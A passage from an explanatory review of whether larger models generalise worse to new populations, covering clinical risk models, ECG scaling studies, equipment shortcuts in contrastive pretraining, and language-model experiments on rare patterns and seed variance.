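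On held-out patients from the training database, the four methods did not differ significantly (P = 0.10). On other databases, both conventional methods ranked significantly higher than both deep networks. Boosted trees did about as well as logistic regression, although they were among the models that transferred badly in the Dresden and Boston study. No single ranking by complexity therefore fits both studies.

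The P values also don't establish that deep networks lose more performance when they are moved. If the typical difference in rank stays the same, the test statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. It was 6.2 for the internal tests, which had at most 16 comparisons, and 34.6 for the external tests, which had up to 160. The deep networks could have had the same modest disadvantage in both settings, and it could have been easier to detect in the external tests because there were more of them.

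The amount of training data explains more. The deep networks did worse when John and colleagues trained them on the four smaller databases, some of which had very few cases. A transformer trained on a Korean database with 41 lung cancer cases scored 0.85 on held-out patients, only about ten of whom had the disease, but did badly on other databases. Models trained on the two largest databases, one of which had 306,923 dementia cases, did not differ significantly (P = 0.63).

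Deep networks can also transfer much better than simple models. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, trained models at one Korean hospital and tested them at another and on MIMIC-IV. The table gives AUROCs for four of their five models, first with data up to the onset of injury and then with data ending 72 hours earlier.

| Model | Home, onset | Second Korean hospital, onset | Boston, onset | Home, 72 hours | Second Korean hospital, 72 hours | Boston, 72 hours |
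|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.620 |

At onset, the deep networks scored above 0.95 in Boston while the simpler models fell below 0.70. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the networks' ability to model changes over time. The task may also have become easy for them. The study defines kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, so a network that follows creatinine up to onset can partly detect the injury itself, whichever hospital the records come from.

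The networks' lead was less consistent for predictions three days ahead, which are harder. The ranking reversed at the second Korean hospital, where boosted trees outperformed both networks, but the transformer stayed ahead in Boston. The Boston data contained only 273 cases of kidney injury, so the smaller differences there are uncertain.

### Measuring performance by similarity to the training cohort

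An average score at a new hospital mixes patients like those in the training cohort with patients unlike them. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on the original cohort, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of patient well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error measures how much a patient differs from that cohort. A new patient counts as similar if the error is below the 90th percentile of errors in the original cohort. The new hospital needs only the autoencoder, not the original records.

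They tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter. A logistic regression trained on four of the hospitals predicted death within 30 days at the fifth. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). It divides neatly between groups:

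overall Brier score = share similar × their score + share dissimilar × their score

At all five hospitals, the error was much higher for dissimilar patients. Some of the difference could reflect a higher death rate among them. Predicting a group's true average risk for every patient in it gives a Brier score of 0.029 if 3% die and 0.074 if 8% die. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the death rate in this way, also differed between the groups.

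Azizmalayeri and colleagues also reweighted each new hospital's patients to match the original cohort. At Hospital 4, this removed most of the gap between internal and external results. The error there rose gradually as patients differed more from the original cohort, then sharply in the most dissimilar tenth, so the researchers suggest using the model with a warning for such patients. But the hospital had only about 78 deaths, so the estimate for any tenth of its patients is imprecise.

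At Hospital 5, the gap remained after matching. Its death rate after reweighting was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, so patients with similar recorded data had different risks. Matching on the inputs can't correct that difference, though recalibration might.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested only logistic regression, but applying the method to models of different complexity would help to explain a rank reversal. If boosted trees trained in Boston performed worse than the EBM only among patients unlike the Boston cohort, Dresden could use boosted trees for the rest. If they also performed worse among similar patients, unfamiliar patients could not fully explain the reversal. The albumin problem could appear among these similar patients, because a Dresden patient can have an albumin level that is ordinary in Boston but a different risk from a Boston patient with the same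 level.

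## Electrocardiograms: 120 models of different sizes on one dataset

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Hospitals usually record twelve leads, each showing that activity from a different angle. The Dresden and Boston study couldn't isolate the effect of size because it compared different types of model. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* by training more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on one collection of ECGs and testing them on others.

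### Four series of models

The training dataset, CODE, has 2.3 million recordings from 1.6 million patients in Brazil. Its six labels cover irregular, slow and fast heartbeats and faults in electrical conduction. The researchers trained the models on up to 90% of CODE and kept 10% to test them on data from the same collection.

The models were either ResNets or transformers, and each architecture was trained in two ways. Supervised models learned to predict the six labels, while self-supervised models were trained without them. Of these self-supervised models, the transformers learned to fill in hidden heartbeats by choosing from a fixed set of typical heartbeat shapes, and the ResNets learned to recognise which pieces of ECG came from the same patient.

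Each architecture comes in ten sizes, so only about 40 models can be used to measure the effect of size with the full training set. Most of the others were trained on less data. The eleven outside tests also come from only five collections. Five of the tests use the same German collection, PTB-XL, with different sets of labels, and three use records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data.

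### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or its amount of training data. Li and colleagues measured performance by the loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. For a model with N parameters, they fitted

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and A × N^(−α) is the excess loss, which shrinks as the model grows, and shrinks faster when α is larger. Making the model 10 times larger multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), which is 0.50 if α is 0.3 and 0.79 if α is 0.1.

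Suppose E is 0.10 and a model with a million parameters has a loss of 0.18.

| Parameters | Loss if α = 0.3 | Loss if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 10 million | 0.140 | 0.164 |
| 100 million | 0.120 | 0.150 |

With the smaller exponent, halving the excess takes a model about 1,000 times as large.

The full law adds a similar term, B × D^(−β), for the number of training recordings, D. It also implies how best to divide a computing budget, which is roughly proportional to N × D, between model size and data. At the best division, the same small percentage increase in N or D lowers the loss equally, and the best model size grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β). On one outside test, CPSC2018, the fitted law implies that with 100 times the computing, supervised transformers should have about 1.6 times the parameters and 63 times the data, while self-supervised transformers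 should have about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data.

### Loss at home and loss outside

On data from the home population, the supervised models improved little beyond about a million parameters. Their scaling exponents were high, at 0.94 for transformers and 0.91 for ResNets. At those exponents, going from 20,000 to a million parameters removes about 97% of the excess loss. Beyond that, the amount of data limited performance. The self-supervised models showed no such plateau, probably because their training tasks leave more to learn than predicting six labels does.

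To relate the two kinds of loss, Li and colleagues fitted

outside excess loss ≈ K × (home excess loss)^κ

The transfer exponent κ gives the proportional improvement outside for each proportional improvement at home. If κ is 1, halving the home excess also halves the outside excess. If κ is below 1, halving the home excess reduces the outside excess by less than half.

| Series | Mean κ over the eleven tests | Fall in outside excess when home excess halves |
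|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformers | 0.128 | 8% |
| Supervised ResNets | 0.133 | 9% |
| Self-supervised ResNets | 0.270 | 17% |
| Self-supervised transformers | 0.466 | 28% |

Of the 44 exponents, 43 were below 1, so outside loss fell as home loss fell, but more slowly. In this "wider gap" pattern, the larger model is still the better choice at the new hospital.

The differences between the series are less certain. The one exponent above 1, at 1.63, raises the mean for self-supervised transformers from 0.35 to 0.47. Home loss also measures success at the training puzzle for self-supervised models but diagnosis for supervised ones, so halving it is not equivalent for the two. Eight of the 44 exponents are exactly 0.050 and none is lower, which suggests that the fitting software did not allow lower values. One of these eight, the supervised ResNets' exponent for predicting a patient's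 sex, is the denominator in the paper's headline claim that self-supervised training transfers up to 7.6 times as efficiently.

### What the fitted curve can't show

Li and colleagues take the positive size exponents as evidence that outside performance improves with size. But their law requires α to be zero or more, so with a positive A, the curve can only fall or stay flat as the model grows, whatever the data. The law for κ has the same restriction. Neither fit could have shown larger models performing worse outside, so evidence on that question has to come from the losses themselves.

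An appendix lists the lowest loss in each size range for each of the four series on each of the eleven tests. In 42 of the 44 combinations of series and test, models with more than 100 million parameters had a lower outside loss than those with fewer than 100,000. Both exceptions are supervised series on the same test, in which models predict 19 descriptions of the shape of the ECG trace in PTB-XL. The table compares that test with one for heart rhythm on the same collection.

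| Parameters | Rhythm, supervised ResNet | Shape, supervised ResNet | Shape, supervised transformer | Shape, self-supervised ResNet | Shape, self-supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.074 | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.058 | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| 1 to 10 million | 0.053 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.169 |
| 10 to 100 million | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
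| Over 100 million | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.205 | 0.177 | 0.172 |

The supervised ResNets probably show a rank reversal here. Their home loss was still falling between 100,000 and a million parameters, so the largest network should have a lower home loss than the best network in that range. But it does worse than that network on the shape test, 0.193 to 0.177.

Unlike the ResNets, the supervised transformers also got worse on the home test as they grew beyond 10 million parameters, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too little data. The scaling law can't represent that either. A developer could have seen from the home test that the largest transformer was a poor choice, but the ResNets' home loss showed no such problem.

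On the other ten tests, the largest models sometimes scored below smaller ones, but never by more than 0.0013. So there is one clear exception to the general improvement, and its cause is uncertain. Supervised training on six rhythm and conduction labels may lead a large network to discard details of shape. But the self-supervised ResNets, which were trained without those labels, also did worse on shape beyond a million parameters.

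The comparison at the top of the size range isn't entirely fair either. The peak learning rate for the largest models was one tenth of that for the others. Each architecture also has only one configuration in the top range and two or three in every other range, which gives the smaller models more chances at a low score.

Architecture often mattered more than size. On eight of the eleven tests, the best supervised ResNet with fewer than 100,000 parameters had a lower loss than the supervised transformer with more than 100 million.

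### A new classifier for every dataset

For each external test, Li and colleagues froze the model and trained a linear probe on the new collection, usually on 80% of the labelled recordings. As with Gevaert and colleagues' tumour slides, this tests the model's features rather than a finished classifier from Brazil.

Retraining the probe on a new population can hide a cohort artefact. If a feature predicts disease in Brazil and health in Germany, a probe trained on German patients gives it the opposite sign, whereas a classifier trained in Brazil and applied unchanged would keep the original sign and make errors. The probe also gets more inputs from larger models, because transformer width rises from 24 to 768, so part of the gain from size may come from a more flexible final classifier.

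The way Li and colleagues chose checkpoints also favours good outside results. They tested each model every 3,000 training steps, for up to 1.5 million steps, and reported the best result. Teney and colleagues had found on tumour slides that longer training could raise home accuracy while lowering accuracy at a new hospital. Reporting the best of up to 500 checkpoints would hide most of that harm. A new hospital with no labelled outcomes cannot identify the best checkpoint.

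### Training on 927 labels

Li and colleagues also trained models on 160,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV, using 927 diagnosis codes for circulatory diseases, some very rare, as labels. Using more labels improved performance on MIMIC-IV, but the effect on outside data varied widely depending on which labels they included.

With all 927 labels, the supervised transformers did not improve steadily on CPSC2018 as they grew, and they did worse than the supervised ResNets and the self-supervised transformers. The supervised ResNets did about as well as the self-supervised ResNets, so training with many labels doesn't always make large models transfer badly. The transformers may have lacked data. They had less than a tenth as many recordings as the models trained on CODE, and supervised transformers overfitted even on CODE.

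### Small models that match large ones

Other ECG studies have found little benefit from size. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained models on 26 clinical tasks. ECG-CPC, with 3.8 million parameters, led in five of seven task categories against models with up to 97 million. It is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the signal forward in time. But it was also trained on 10.7 million recordings, while two of the largest models were trained on 174,000. All the tests were in-distribution, so the result shows that a small model can perform well, but not that it transfers better to new populations.

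*Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) made a more controlled comparison within the state-space design. A network 512 units wide outperformed networks of 768 and 1,024 units, and four layers outperformed six on most tasks. With most training methods, performance kept improving as the pretraining data grew to 11 million recordings. The wider networks may have done worse partly because of tuning, since the best learning rate usually falls as width grows.

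The larger versions of HuBERT-ECG, a published transformer, also did no better than the smallest. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) froze each version and trained simple classifiers on its features. For conduction faults in PTB-XL, the median F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.79 for the small version, 0.77 for the base version and 0.78 for the large one. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a 30-million-parameter HuBERT-ECG outperformed a 188-million-parameter one after fine-tuning.

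However, one of the largest models did best in Li and colleagues' own comparison of fine-tuned public models. ECG-FM, a self-supervised transformer with 91 million parameters, had a mean AUROC of 0.882. HuBERT-ECG, a transformer of nearly the same size (93 million), scored 0.839, below a much smaller ResNet (3.9 million) that scored 0.848.

Larger models also predicted clinical outcomes better in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which studied over 100 models at a much larger scale, up to 2.1 billion parameters. The models learned from many bedside signals, not just ECGs. The training and test patients were different people, but all came from MIMIC-III, so the improvement is an in-distribution result.

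### Finished classifiers on other devices

Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, fine-tuned eight models on twelve-lead hospital ECGs, then ran them without retraining on single-lead recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. Li and colleagues' probes could not test this kind of transfer. The table gives AUROCs for four of the models. The hospital column averages 24 tasks, while the device columns cover only a few heart rhythms.

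| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hospital, 12 leads | Handheld | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 3.8 | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| RELAY | 7.1 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECGFounder | 33.8 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ECG-JEPA | 87.2 | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.704 |

ECG-CPC, the smallest model, was the best on hospital data but did far worse than the larger ECG-JEPA on both devices. This is the opposite of the usual worry that larger models generalise worse. But the two largest models in the study, with 90 and 97 million parameters, scored only 0.499 and 0.612 on the handheld device, so size doesn't explain the ranking.

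The treatment of missing leads explains some of it. Most of the models take twelve leads as input and receive zeros for the eleven that the device doesn't record. RELAY, which Coppola and colleagues designed, processes only the leads that exist. When they trained and tested a version of RELAY of the same size with zeros in place of missing leads, its AUROC on reduced hospital recordings was about 0.06 lower.

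### Features that reveal the recording equipment

In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) also tested finished classifiers on new data, this time from other countries. They pretrained a ResNet called CAPE on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. The Brazilian recordings came from CODE. They then froze CAPE, trained small networks on Boston patients to predict age and sex from its features, and tested these networks elsewhere.

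CAPE was pretrained in two ways. In one, each training batch mixed recordings from all four cohorts, and in the other, each batch came from a single cohort. The table gives AUROC for predicting sex and the average error, in years, for predicting age.

| Test cohort | Used in pretraining | Sex, mixed batches | Sex, single-cohort batches | Age error, mixed | Age error, single-cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
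| Boston | Yes | 0.939 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Brazil | Yes | 0.600 | 0.935 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 0.659 | 0.942 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| UK Biobank | No | 0.974 | 0.977 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Germany (PTB-XL) | No | 0.937 | 0.947 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

With mixed batches, the Boston classifiers failed in Brazil and Shanghai. The age error in Brazil was larger than if every patient had been assigned the average age. Half the patients there fall within a 25-year age range, so if their ages are roughly normally distributed, guessing the average would be wrong by about 15 years.

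It seems odd that the failures came in two cohorts from CAPE's training data and not in the two unseen cohorts. Khattak and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found that most cohorts formed separate clusters, though the Boston and German recordings overlapped. Within Boston, recordings from patients of different ethnicities were mixed together, but the Brazilian recordings split into two clusters that matched two types of recording device. The researchers concluded that the clusters came mainly from differences in equipment rather than differences between patients.

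The device split in Brazil is good evidence for this, though the plots can't exclude other causes, such as how each hospital processed its files. Only the Boston data included ethnicity, so the researchers couldn't compare its effect across countries. The UK Biobank recordings formed a separate cluster, but the Boston classifiers still worked on them, so separation doesn't guarantee failure. This may be because pretraining rewarded CAPE for separating Brazil and Shanghai from Boston but never compared UK recordings with Boston ones.

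### Why single-cohort batches work

CAPE learns by contrastive training. Each batch has 1,024 recordings, two from each of 512 patients. For recording i, the network must pick out the same patient's other recording, j, from the remaining 1,023. The loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s measures how similar the features of two recordings are, the sum covers all 1,023 candidates k, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when i resembles j much more than it resembles anything else in the batch.

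Suppose a network can recognise only which cohort a recording comes from, and each of the four cohorts supplies a quarter of a mixed batch. The network can rule out the 768 of the 1,023 candidates that come from other cohorts. Guessing among the remaining 255 lowers the loss from log 1,023, or 6.93, to log 255, or 5.54. The network can achieve this without learning anything about hearts, because any trace of the hospital's equipment is enough to identify the cohort, and a patient's two recordings usually share that trace.

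In a single-cohort batch, all 1,023 candidates come from the same cohort, so recognising the cohort rules out none of them and the loss stays at 6.93. In the loss formula, if sharing a cohort adds an amount c to the similarity of two recordings, every term in the numerator and denominator is multiplied by exp(c/τ), and the factor cancels. Training therefore no longer rewards the network for encoding the cohort, though it doesn't penalise it either. To lower the loss, the network has to find differences between patients within a cohort.

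The method removes only differences between cohorts. The Brazilian cohort has two types of device, so a network can still lower its loss on a Brazilian batch by telling them apart. Drawing each batch from a single type of device would prevent this too. A similar shortcut exists in brain recordings, where features can identify the person recorded.

The CAPE results also show that Li and colleagues' kind of test can miss failures that appear when a classifier is moved between cohorts. When Khattak and colleagues trained new classifiers within each cohort, features from mixed batches did better than those from pretraining on any one cohort. Their mean AUROC for sex was 0.955, against 0.942 for the best single-cohort pretraining. The features contained plenty of information about Brazilian patients, and the failure appeared only when a classifier fitted to Boston patients was applied to those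 patients' features.

Khattak and colleagues used one size of network, so their study can't show whether larger ones encode the equipment more strongly. The three sizes of HuBERT-ECG offer a rough check. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* measured how often a recording's ten nearest neighbours in the model's features came from the same dataset, and how often they shared its diagnosis.

| HuBERT-ECG version | Same dataset, conduction task | Same diagnosis, conduction task | Same dataset, atrial fibrillation task | Same diagnosis, atrial fibrillation task |
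|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Base | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Large | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The paper describes a clear trend in which larger versions separate the datasets more and the diagnoses less. These scores support at most the claim about diagnoses, and only for conduction faults. All three versions grouped recordings by dataset more than by diagnosis, and the smallest did so about as strongly as the largest.

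## Language models: cases where size helps most on unseen data

In the ECG experiments, larger models usually gained less on outside data than on data from the training source. For some language models, by contrast, size makes little difference on new cases from the training source but a large difference on cases from other sources.

### New participants and new experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, written out as text. A record might describe a shape, the key the participant pressed and the feedback for each trial, and the model predicts the next key press.

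The metric is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the participant chose. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, and giving the chosen option a probability of 60% scores 0.51.

Oh and Gobet's main comparison uses eight models, five from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama 3. In the two families outside this comparison, the larger models are also newer and accept longer inputs, so size isn't the only difference. After fine-tuning, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, and between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the gain in nats from a tenfold increase in size.

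| Family | Fine-tuned? | New participants, familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | No | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 | Yes | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | No | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Before fine-tuning, the gain from size on unseen experiments was 1.2 to 1.9 times the gain on familiar ones. After fine-tuning, it was about seven times as large, because fine-tuning removed most of the large models' lead on familiar experiments but much less of it on unseen ones. The unseen experiments may be harder, which would leave more room for models to differ, but difficulty alone can't fully explain why size helps more on them.

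One reason is that the small models had more room to improve. Fine-tuning improved the smallest Qwen3 model by 0.203 nats on familiar experiments and the largest by 0.138. Human choices are also partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them, and all eight models may be close to that limit. Oh and Gobet add that the limit could instead come from their training method.

Scores also depended on how many parameters were trained during fine-tuning. The study used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices whose size grows with a number called the rank. On familiar experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model at rank 64 scored 0.513, close to the 0.516 of a 14-billion-parameter model at rank 4. The study tested unseen experiments only at rank 16, so it doesn't show whether a higher rank can make up for a smaller model there.

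Fine-tuning also helped much less on unseen experiments. On familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model, but only three did on unseen ones. An untuned 14-billion-parameter model was therefore a better choice for a new experiment than most of the fine-tuned models.

Oh and Gobet's result is good evidence that size helps with new tasks, but only indirect evidence about new populations. The new participants took part in the same experiments as the people in the training data, so that test is in-distribution by the definitions used here. The unseen experiments changed both the task and the people. Moving a kidney model to a hospital abroad is an intermediate case, because the task stays the same but the patients and the measurements change. The closest equivalent in this study would be an experiment from the training data repeated in another country, which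 Oh and Gobet didn't test separately.

Oh and Gobet tested whether the models mostly continue the pattern of a participant's previous choices, as earlier critics had suggested. They removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained. Without the instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than chance, so previous choices alone were not enough. Some of the drop may have come from the odd wording, which was unlike the training text. The test also used familiar experiments, so it doesn't show which information helped the larger models on new ones.

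### Why larger models retain rare patterns

Larger models' advantage on new tasks may arise because these tasks draw on patterns that were rare in the pretraining text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) that small models learn such patterns briefly and then overwrite them, while larger models keep them.

They start with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for only a fixed number of features. The value of a feature for reducing the average loss is

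utility = how often its task appears × how much the feature contributes to that task

The best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and its features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 5%, and its main feature contributes 1.

| Feature | Utility |
|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.950 |
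| Common task, second | 0.238 |
| Common task, third | 0.106 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| Rare task, main feature | 0.050 |
| Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task. When a batch of rare examples arrives, training moves the network some way towards learning the rare feature. The following batches, which contain only common examples, move it back because the common task's fourth feature is more useful. At the next rare batch, the network has to start learning the rare feature again from nothing. A network with room for five features can keep the rare feature alongside the four common ones. The common task also has less error left to correct, so its updates are weaker and undo less of the rare feature's learning between rare batches.

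Huang and colleagues tested the role of forgetting by withholding the rare task for several steps, then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. This changed the gaps between rare examples but not their total number. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more. Narrow networks lost nearly everything they had learned about the rare task between batches, while wide ones kept enough to build on.

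In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text for about 50,000 steps. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them as if they were hours on a clock face. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. They varied how often the examples appeared in the training text, down to one every ten batches.

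Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on held-out examples, so they had learned the rule and not just the training examples. On clock addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies learned the rule. Longer gaps between examples again hurt learning when the overall frequency stayed the same.

The researchers also looked for interference inside the models by measuring the cosine of the angle between updates from ordinary text and a direction that affected the comparison task. The cosine is zero when the two are at right angles. It averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text therefore kept disturbing what the smaller model had learned about the task.

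The experiment used held-out examples of the same tasks, so it doesn't test transfer to a new source. Huang and colleagues also caution that they tried only two inserted tasks and no very large models, and that differences in what models can represent and how efficiently they use data matter too. They suggest that showing a rare task more often could be cheaper than training a larger model. This is risky when there are few rare examples, as with the blond men in CelebA, where repeating the smaller class did badly in long training runs.

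### A rare skill or a rare quirk

The mechanism depends on how often a pattern appears and how much it lowers the training loss, not on whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The mechanism should therefore also apply to cohort artefacts, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this inference.

Suppose that 100 of the 50,000 patients in the kidney example take a drug that damages the kidneys. Another 100 stayed on a ward whose blood analyser gave falsely low sodium readings for a month, when the ward was full of very sick people. A small network might miss both patterns, while a large one learns both. Each pattern improves the large network's score on held-out home patients. At the hospital abroad, the drug still damages kidneys, but a sodium reading in that range is genuine and carries a different risk. Whether the large network still outperforms the small one there depends on which pattern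 affects more patients.

The inserted examples in the OLMo experiment shared a rule, and remembering several at once helped the larger models find it. Retention had a different effect in the memorisation argument for spurious features, where a large network stored the exceptions one by one and kept using the background. A direct test of whether retention can hurt generalisation in language models would insert, at the same range of frequencies, a rule that holds in the training text and reverses in the test set. If the retention account is right, the larger models should do worse than the small ones on the reversed rule at frequencies where the small ones never learned it.

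### Finding examples on which a larger model is worse

Chance differences between training runs also matter most for rare patterns. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the data. Late in training, predictions became more alike across runs for the larger models but not for the smallest. For infrequent tokens, the runs agreed less at the end of training than at the start. If a large model fails on a rare case that a small one gets right, retraining either one with a different seed might reverse the result.

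*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to tell whether a larger model does worse on some examples because of its size or because of random variation between runs. The models tested were versions of BERT, an early transformer, and are tiny by current standards, but the method doesn't depend on size. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the Large model was wrong on 4.5% of examples that the next size down got right. But two runs of the smaller model disagreed on about 8% of examples, though their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so the 4.5% figure alone is not evidence that the larger size did harm.

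The method has four steps:

1. Train many models of each size with different seeds. Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten of each and fine-tuned each of those five times.
2. For every test example, subtract the share of small models that got it right from the share of large models that did. If 90% of the small models and 10% of the large ones were right, the difference is −0.8.
3. Repeat the subtraction with two mixed groups, each containing half the small models and half the large ones. Size can't explain a difference between these groups, so any that appears is due to chance.
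4. Pick a cut-off, such as −0.4, and count the examples below it in steps 2 and 3. The first count minus the second gives a minimum for the share of examples on which larger models really are worse.

The result is a lower bound because the mixed groups tend to overestimate the number of false alarms. If the large models are at least as good as the small ones on an example, the mixed groups fall below the cut-off at least as often as the real comparison does.

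Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points between the smallest and largest model sizes on 4.22% of examples, compared with 0.35% expected by chance. The largest models were therefore worse on at least about 4% of examples, although their overall accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. This minimum ranged from 1% to 4% across three tasks. For these figures, the researchers combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one, because versions that share their pretraining are not independent. Treating all 50 models as independent would have given 6%.

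Bad labels explain some of these cases. In a blind check of the sentence task, the first author judged 66% of the labels correct among examples where the larger models did much worse, and 86% among the rest. Too many examples in the first group were correctly labelled for bad labels to be the full explanation, but the researchers couldn't find anything those correctly labelled examples had in common.

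The test examples came from the same source as the training data. Applying the method to patients from a new hospital would show whether a larger model is worse for some of them, even if it is better on average. The method needs far fewer runs than Zhong and colleagues used. With two pretrained models of each size, they still got a minimum of 1.9% for the same comparison. Someone with only one pretrained model of each size could repeat just the fine-tuning, which caused two to eight times as much variation as pretraining. The conclusion would then apply only to those two models.

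Overall scores can mislead in the same way. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its results at first improved steadily with more training data, and the best and worst differed by 14 test items out of 1,000. One of the steps was statistically significant after allowing for the choice of test items. But when the team retrained the model at all four data sizes with three new seeds, the averages differed by a single item. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the size of the model, but the same error is possible when comparing model sizes, because a confidence interval calculated over patients doesn't include variation between training runs.

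### One outside test set doesn't predict another

Early work on BERT had already shown that the benefit of size depends on the test set. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared five model sizes across 14 datasets on *effective robustness*, which is how much better a model does on outside data than other models that score the same on data like their training data. Larger models had higher average effective robustness when judging whether reviews were positive, but not when answering questions or comparing sentences.

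A larger model can be more accurate on outside data without gaining effective robustness if its home score is also higher. In one case, effective robustness fell as models grew. Those models were trained on single sentences from film reviews, and the outside test used whole paragraphs. Liu and colleagues describe the larger models' outside performance as lower in one part of the paper and unchanged in another. If it was unchanged, the larger models had a wider gap between home and outside scores but did not rank below the smaller models on the outside test.

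Results are similar for more recent models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fine-tuned language models on 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs, then tested them on seven others. The task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs for models trained on SNLI, which comes from image captions. MNLI covers ten genres of speech and writing, and SciTail comes from science exams. HANS and PAWS contain pairs designed to fool a model that only checks whether the sentences share words. Guessing gives 50%.

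| Model and parameters | SNLI (home) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| SmolLM, 3 billion | 97.3 | 90.5 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 76.3 |

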